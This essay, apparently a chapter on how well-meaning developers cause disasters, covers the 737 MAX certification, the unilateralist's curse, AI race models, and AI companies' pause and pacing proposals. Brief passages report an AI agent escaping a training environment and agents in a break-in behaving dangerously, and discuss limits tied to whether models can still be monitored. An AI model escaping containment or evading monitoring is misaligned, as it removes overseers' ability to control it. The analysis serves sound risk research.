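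In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. People who felt under pressure may have been keener to answer, or more afraid to. Even if only half had replied and nobody else felt pressure, about 20 percent of those surveyed would have felt it, which is a lot for people whose job is to be independent. The survey covered pressure in general, so it doesn't show whether pressure affected any decision about MCAS.

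In a draft survey from 2020, 43 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. Barkett and colleagues compare this delegation of oversight to AI developers testing their own models.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with those employees. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so, especially through pay and layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates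 for individual MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back in 2019.

### Between the two crashes

The aircraft that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610 had nearly been lost the day before. A mechanic had fitted a faulty sensor, which made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, which saved the flight. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser problem or how the crew had dealt with it. The next crew took off without knowing about either, and on 29 October 2018 the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

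On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to respond to the problem, but neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November. The FAA estimated the risk over the life of the fleet and concluded that there would be more fatal crashes if nobody corrected MCAS. It let the MAX keep flying because it expected the directive to control the danger until Boeing finished a software fix.

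A high lifetime risk can be compatible with a low risk over a few months, so a temporary measure is not always foolish. But this one relied on pilots recognising the problem in time, the same assumption that the first crash had thrown into doubt. The record so far was also alarming. The MAX had crashed once in its first 17 months of service. If crashes continued at that average rate, the chance of at least one more in the 4.3 months that followed was

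1 − e^(−4.3/17) ≈ 0.22

or more than one in five. One crash is too little evidence for a precise estimate, and the directive should have reduced the risk, while the growing fleet increased it. Still, the FAA would have needed strong evidence that the directive worked before relying on it.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

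### Was Boeing well-intentioned?

The best evidence of sincere error comes from internal messages written before the crashes. Engineers asked good questions about MCAS, and colleagues gave them wrong answers in emails they had no reason to expect outsiders to read. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Teal approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing told the committee that its specialists had considered repeated false activations and decided pilots could handle them with familiar techniques. Nothing suggests that anyone at Boeing expected the aircraft to crash.

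There is also evidence of deliberate deception. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in an agreement to defer prosecution, but an admission made to avoid a trial does not prove that either employee lied. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in March 2022.

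According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department said in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme, then agreed a year later not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms. Fortune (2025) reports that the department cited improvements at Boeing and the risk of losing before a jury. The trial judge dismissed the case in November 2025. He found the families' objections compelling but said he could not refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the department about the public interest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

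The appeals court rejected the families' petitions on 31 March 2026. It then refused to rehear them, according to a May report, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing therefore has no conviction in this case, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaks the new agreement. Payments to the victims' estates from a $444.5 million fund were about to begin in September, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026).

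People can sincerely believe that an aircraft is safe and still mislead a regulator about it. If they are sure that pilots can handle MCAS, closer scrutiny and extra training look like a waste of money, and playing MCAS down seems harmless. But scrutiny is most useful when developers are sincerely wrong. The engineers who misjudged MCAS were probably well-intentioned, but that description does not fit the plan to play MCAS down or the continued deliveries of aircraft with an alert that Boeing knew did not work.

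### Measuring drift before an accident

Critics of Dekker's account object that drift can be recognised only in hindsight, because almost any series of compromises looks like sensible engineering unless it ends in a crash. The MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737, and few people describe the earlier ones as steps towards disaster. If "drift" only means that danger gradually increased before an accident, the concept cannot help anyone prevent future accidents.

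In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argued that companies under competitive pressure need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. He thought this more promising than adding a larger safety margin, because people tend to use up the extra margin by working faster or more cheaply.

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing could have compared each version of MCAS with the one it first assessed, and restarted the safety analysis once the software's authority had grown by, say, half. The March 2016 redesign would have easily exceeded that limit.

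It could also have timed ordinary airline crews who did not know what was coming, with all the alarms sounding. To support the assumption that no more than 5 percent of crews would react too late, Boeing would have needed about 60 crews to respond in time without a single failure, because

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Checking each defence separately would have caught the broken sensor alert before the first delivery. The checks would have been expensive, but far less expensive than grounding the fleet.

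Detecting a general bias towards saving money is harder. A reviewer would need to examine about 400 decisions to distinguish the 55 percent bias in the earlier example from chance with reasonable confidence. Nobody knows the right percentage either, since a safe programme also chooses the cheaper option much of the time. As with tests of groupthink, the reviewer would also have to include programmes that turned out well.

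Repeating the survey of the FAA's representatives every year would be simpler. A rise in reported pressure could prompt an investigation before anyone had proved a design unsafe. The FAA would need to receive the results directly. Boeing had both the 2016 survey and the ten-second simulator result before the MAX was certified, but the committee got the survey from a whistleblower after both crashes.

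## When several well-meaning developers share one risk

In most industries, a careful company can protect its own customers even when a rival is careless. The faults in Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, did not endanger passengers on Airbus planes. But a careful company cannot protect its customers from a rival's technology that could harm everybody, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes human control. One developer's mistake is enough to cause the harm, and the more developers there are, the more likely such a mistake becomes, even if all of them are altruistic and unbiased.

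### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which affects them all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

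In their model, each actor wants to go ahead with a project only if its true value to the world is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each makes an estimate with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor will wrongly go ahead if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of

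p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If five actors judge the project independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58

The average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders thought the winner was paying too much.

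Real developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not fully independent. If five developers always made the same error, the risk that any of them went ahead would be no higher than for a single developer. But if a shared bias raised all five estimates by half a unit, on top of their independent errors, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

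Bostrom and colleagues give some historical examples. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits in Australia. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits' descendants devastated farmland. In the 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Their decision is harder to judge than Austin's.

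### Raising the bar, or deferring to others

One remedy is for each actor to require a higher estimate before acting. If each of the five waits for an estimate above about +0.8 instead of zero, each has only a 3.4 percent chance of acting, and the chance that anyone goes ahead falls back to 16 percent. This would rarely block a very good project. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five would still go ahead more than 98 percent of the time.

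The best threshold depends on the number of actors and the kinds of project they face. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that it is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four if good and bad projects are equally common. An actor can reach a similar answer by asking what the project would probably be worth if everyone else had decided against it. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value.

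The higher threshold works well only if everyone adopts it, which is a serious problem for any developer thinking of holding back alone. If one of the five waits for +0.8 and the others carry on as before, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls only from 58 to 52 percent. Even if that actor withdraws completely, the chance is still 50 percent.

Actors could also share their evidence, but that may be slow, the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and they may still disagree afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that actors sometimes defer to the group while keeping their own opinions. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the risk in the example to 16 percent, and a majority vote would cut it to about 3 percent. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms,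 until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

A vote among those able to act may still be biased. People who thought a technology was too dangerous may never have learned to build it, so they would have no vote. This is a particular problem for AI, since somebody who believes nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to found a company to build it. Including outsiders would help, though they may know less about the technology.

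Deference can also prevent good actions. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, so Daniel Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had deferred to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many advances have come from people who defied their contemporaries, but suggest we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also point out that if people are already too obedient, the unilateralist's curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that unilateral action is usually beneficial.

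The case for deference is much stronger for launching a dangerous technology than for warning about one. Other people can check a mistaken warning and reject it, but they may be unable to reverse a launch. Companies also face pressure from schedules and competitors to launch, whereas Thiokol's engineers and many employees in the surveys of workplace silence had strong reasons not to speak up. A rule that made whistleblowers more cautious would add to the existing bias against speaking up.

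### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines competition between developers, which the curse model leaves out. In its scenario, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. It builds a successful AI with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

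Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes each one less safe, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about what would happen if it won.

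Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the chance of a disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
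| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. However, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

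Adding teams can also make a disaster less likely. When e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Nobody has measured μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts for AI. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. If developers underestimate the danger, as many did in earlier cases, they will probably take more shortcuts than the model predicts. The model covers only one race with one winner, while real companies launch new products every few months and can learn from each other's accidents.

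Enmity in the model can come from good intentions. A developer may sincerely believe that a rival would use powerful AI badly, or that a dictatorship would use it to oppress people. That developer would place a low value on the rival's success and accept more risk to prevent it, which can make the race more dangerous.

### "Better us than someone less careful"

Developers often justify dangerous work by saying that somebody less careful would do it otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument for Anthropic. He claims that a company like his can reduce the total risk from AI, including the risk from its competitors, by publishing safety methods for others to use, showing that responsible practices are commercially possible, and arguing for better laws.

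He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

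Whether the argument succeeds depends mainly on how rivals react. Suppose that a company working without competition would take its time and run a 10 percent risk of disaster. A more careful company enters, and each now has an even chance of finishing first. The newcomer runs a risk of 8 percent, but its rival starts to hurry and runs a risk of 20 percent. The total risk is

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 14%

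The newcomer is much safer than its rival, yet its arrival has made a disaster more likely. If the rival had followed the newcomer's example and reduced its own risk to 9 percent, the total risk would have been 8.5 percent, and the newcomer's arrival would have lowered it. Even if the newcomer is right that it is more careful than its rival, that does not show whether its arrival raised or lowered the total risk.

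Once a company has joined the race, it can use the same argument for every further step. Imagine that it always tests its models for 20 percent longer than its rival does. If the rival cuts its testing time by 10 percent before each of ten launches, the careful company will end up with

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

of the testing it started with. It could honestly say each time that it was still the more careful of the two. Companies can also hold this belief about each other, and if five developers each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

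Developers who accept the argument may later give it up if their beliefs about the rival change. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

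AI companies could treat their own version in the same way. Anthropic's argument would be weaker if competitors regularly shortened their testing after Anthropic launched a stronger model, or if they adopted its safety practices no sooner than they would have otherwise. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that competitors do adopt those practices sooner, but he has a stake in the answer, and the story doesn't cover whether they shorten their testing. The test that Barkett and colleagues proposed would help, since it compares each company's policy revisions with its rivals' moves.

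The argument would also be weaker if the company never gave up anything important for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead. A dated list of those decisions, with the reasons recorded at the time, would let outsiders judge how much Anthropic gave up. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be more credible if the company specified in advance which results would lead it to that conclusion.

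### Stopping alone

From 2023 Anthropic had a policy of pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

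This reasoning has some merit, since one actor's withdrawal did little to lower the risk in the example of the curse. But the old commitment also gave outsiders a fixed standard by which to judge the company, and it limited what the company could justify by arguing "better us". Without such a standard, a company that wants to continue has to decide under pressure whether the latest danger is serious enough to stop.

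On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The statement does not directly contradict Amodei's argument, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than its competitors. Its supporters and Anthropic disagree more about whether being safer than competitors is enough.

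OpenAI's recent behaviour suggests that a company can slow down alone, at least for a while. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports another pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

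These pauses followed alarming incidents at OpenAI itself, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop over a danger it had only predicted. They could still help test the "better us" argument. If competitors used the time to improve their own safeguards, stopping alone is less futile than Anthropic feared, but if they only used it to catch up, Anthropic's reasoning looks stronger.

### Slowing down together

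The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described the same problem, saying that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that employees of Google and Meta signed too.

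John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter partly because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This is useful if employees at different companies have been underestimating how many others share their worries. But it is easy to sign a request only for tools, and the signatures don't show who would accept a slowdown if it meant their own company lost its lead.

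In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave, and he feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, whereas they could from current ones.

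His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he also outlined legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint. He still opposed a complete halt, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

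Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. It had a commercial reason to support a slowdown, which could protect its lead. A slowdown may still be a good idea, but Anthropic's interest in one is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits. Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and legislation partly answer this objection.

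Companies may also have to reveal more about their progress, which the race model suggests could be dangerous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Giving the details to evaluators and only the conclusions to rivals is a reasonable compromise, though the public then has to trust the evaluators.

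Agreements have their own version of the unilateralist's curse, because one member can block something that most of the others want. Suppose that an agreement is worth +1 to the world and takes effect only if five companies accept it. With the same errors as before, the chance that all five judge it worthwhile is

0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42

so a good agreement would fail more often than not, even without selfishness. A law that binds every company avoids this problem within one country, but governments can block an international agreement in the same way.

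### What to limit

In late November Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models could become. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

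Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that smarter AI will help to cure diseases and defend against cyberattacks, and that competition keeps power from becoming too concentrated. They therefore want development to continue within limits that can loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin quotes them saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They think companies need shared rules because a cautious company could otherwise fall behind.

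Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure it after a model's initial training on text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also manipulate it, and a limit on loss would encourage them to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

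In the race model, such a limit would block one way of getting ahead but leave another open. A combination of measures would be harder to evade. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger that worries Amodei, but outsiders would need access to a company's internal records to check them.

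Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If companies wait until monitoring starts to fail before they agree on a limit, each will have a model it wants to finish and a reason to prefer a limit just above that model.

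## Failures that careful judgement might also have missed

The explanations so far (biased judgement, untested agreement and lost warnings) assume that somebody could have done better. Some disasters may instead have happened because the developers' science was wrong or their system was too complicated for anyone to understand. Researchers may also find so many missed warnings because they study disasters and already know how they ended.

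### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, as did the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

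Brookings' *Castle Bravo the Largest U.S. Nuclear Explosion* traces the error to the bomb's fuel, lithium deuteride. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when neutrons strike it. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases energy. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do nothing, but very fast neutrons can split it too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

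This gave the bomb a large extra supply of tritium (³H). As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the designers' theory of nuclear reactions was adequate, but their model of this bomb left out an important reaction. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the official reason for the miscalculation was still classified, so outsiders cannot check how the designers made it.

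The size of the Castle Bravo explosion accounts for less of the harm than one would expect, although the case looks like an honest scientific mistake. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, examined the records of the task force that ran the test. The task force's scientists had asked the designers for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. Eleven days before the test, the designers replied that 15 megatons was possible, though they did not expect it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told his staff to use an even higher figure when setting safe distances for aircraft, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have saved lives.

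They also conclude that fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had performed as designed. A 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud 94,000 feet (29 km) high, not very different from Bravo's. The forecasters paid too little attention to debris falling from the stratosphere. Before Bravo, scientists had taken the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert and scaled it up to bombs thousands of times as powerful. The resulting map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger.

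Nobody could have drawn an accurate fallout map with the data available, but the planners knew that theirs was unreliable. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the planners had little confidence in extrapolating from Nevada to the Pacific. They also knew that exploding a bomb on a barge in deep water would produce less local fallout, and they used barges for four of the six tests in the series. They put Bravo on a reef because they wanted detailed measurements, which required instruments on land.

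Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they might have wanted to defend the task force. But their finding about the islands makes the task force look worse, because it rules out the unexpected size of the explosion as an excuse. They also reject the claim that the wind had shifted, which Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made to the press. The task force's own commanders found that the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, within the normal error.

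### A calculation that held

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the much worse possibility that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, 2024). Before they tested the first bomb in July 1945, physicists satisfied themselves that this would not happen. Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos wrote up a calculation in 1946.

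A reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air would gain energy when nitrogen nuclei fused, and lose it when electrons radiated it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller and his colleagues assumed that they would fuse whenever they collided, which greatly exaggerated the danger. They also assumed that the energy released would stay in the air nearby. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The two were closest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

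They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory confirmed the conclusion and extended it to the oceans. They found that an ocean could burn only if it contained about 20 times as much deuterium as it does and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

In both cases, physicists at Los Alamos had to make assumptions about a reaction they did not fully understand. When assessing whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they assumed the most dangerous value, so their conclusion held as long as the true value was no worse. Bravo's designers apparently counted the lithium-7 reaction as zero when they predicted the yield, so their prediction would be wrong if the reaction contributed anything. A bomb designer can't work only from worst cases, but can use a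 separate worst-case estimate to protect people, as Ogle did for the aircraft.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A worst case covers only the dangers that its authors have thought of. Ord and colleagues therefore argue that a calculated risk is not the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

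P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and that there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in its argument. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. For a catastrophe that would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

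A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physicists probably check a report about the end of the world more carefully than an average paper.

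The other assumption is much harder to defend. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, as happened with a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

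Their argument took about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error was

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

which is more than a million times the reported risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. Observers can exist only where a planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

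The formula may also seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. But when there is a plausible mechanism, a developer still has to guess P(X | not A), and can get almost any answer by choosing a suitable guess.

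The formula is more useful for deciding what to check. The Therac-25's fault tree left out programming errors, so more precise data on hardware would not have made its figures more reliable. A second argument that does not depend on the first would help much more. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless, each meant to hold even if the previous ones failed. If each independently had a one in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

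But the reasons may share a hidden assumption, so the true figure is probably higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify so low an estimate of the actual risk.

### Accidents at the limits of knowledge

In a 2011 article, the sociologist John Downer used the term "epistemic accidents" for disasters that happen because an engineering assumption turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to believe it. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost about 18 feet (5.5 metres) of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

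Boeing had expected metal straps to stop a crack in the skin, and a small flap to open and release the pressure safely. It had tested this by driving blades into a pressurised fuselage. But on the Aloha aircraft the glue between overlapping panels had failed, and tiny cracks had spread from many neighbouring rivet holes and joined up. The tests had involved one large cut in sound metal, so they could not have revealed this problem.

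Downer argues that every test relies on assumptions about which conditions matter, and that engineers can never test all of those assumptions. He expects such accidents mostly where a technology goes beyond previous experience. The Aloha aircraft, for example, had made nearly 90,000 flights, although Boeing had designed it for 75,000. He also thinks these accidents teach engineers something new. After the Aloha accident, the industry changed how it inspected old aircraft.

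Organisational failures contributed even to this accident. Boeing had been telling airlines about problems with these joints since the early 1970s. American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and criticised the FAA for requiring inspections of fewer joints than Boeing had proposed. The airline could have found the cracks even though engineers did not know how the roof could fail.

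### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, even when the science is right and the staff are competent. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

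He developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out to show that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, but operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

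Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Meanwhile, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank where an instrument measured the level, so the system seemed to have too much water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's fuel melted. Little radiation escaped from the building.

Each fault was minor, and designers had considered most of them separately. The difficulty was the number of possible combinations. A system with only 100 parts has

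(100 × 99 × 98) ÷ 6 = 161,700

different groups of three, and nobody can test or train for them all. Backups add more parts and therefore more combinations. Perrow thought that better management could not solve this, and that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Yet a very similar failure had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but the plant was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company had not sent any by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins therefore argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal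 accident, although it was Perrow's leading example of one. The operators could not have worked out what was happening from first principles, but someone who knew about Davis-Besse could have explained this kind of failure to them beforehand.

### Organisations that rarely fail

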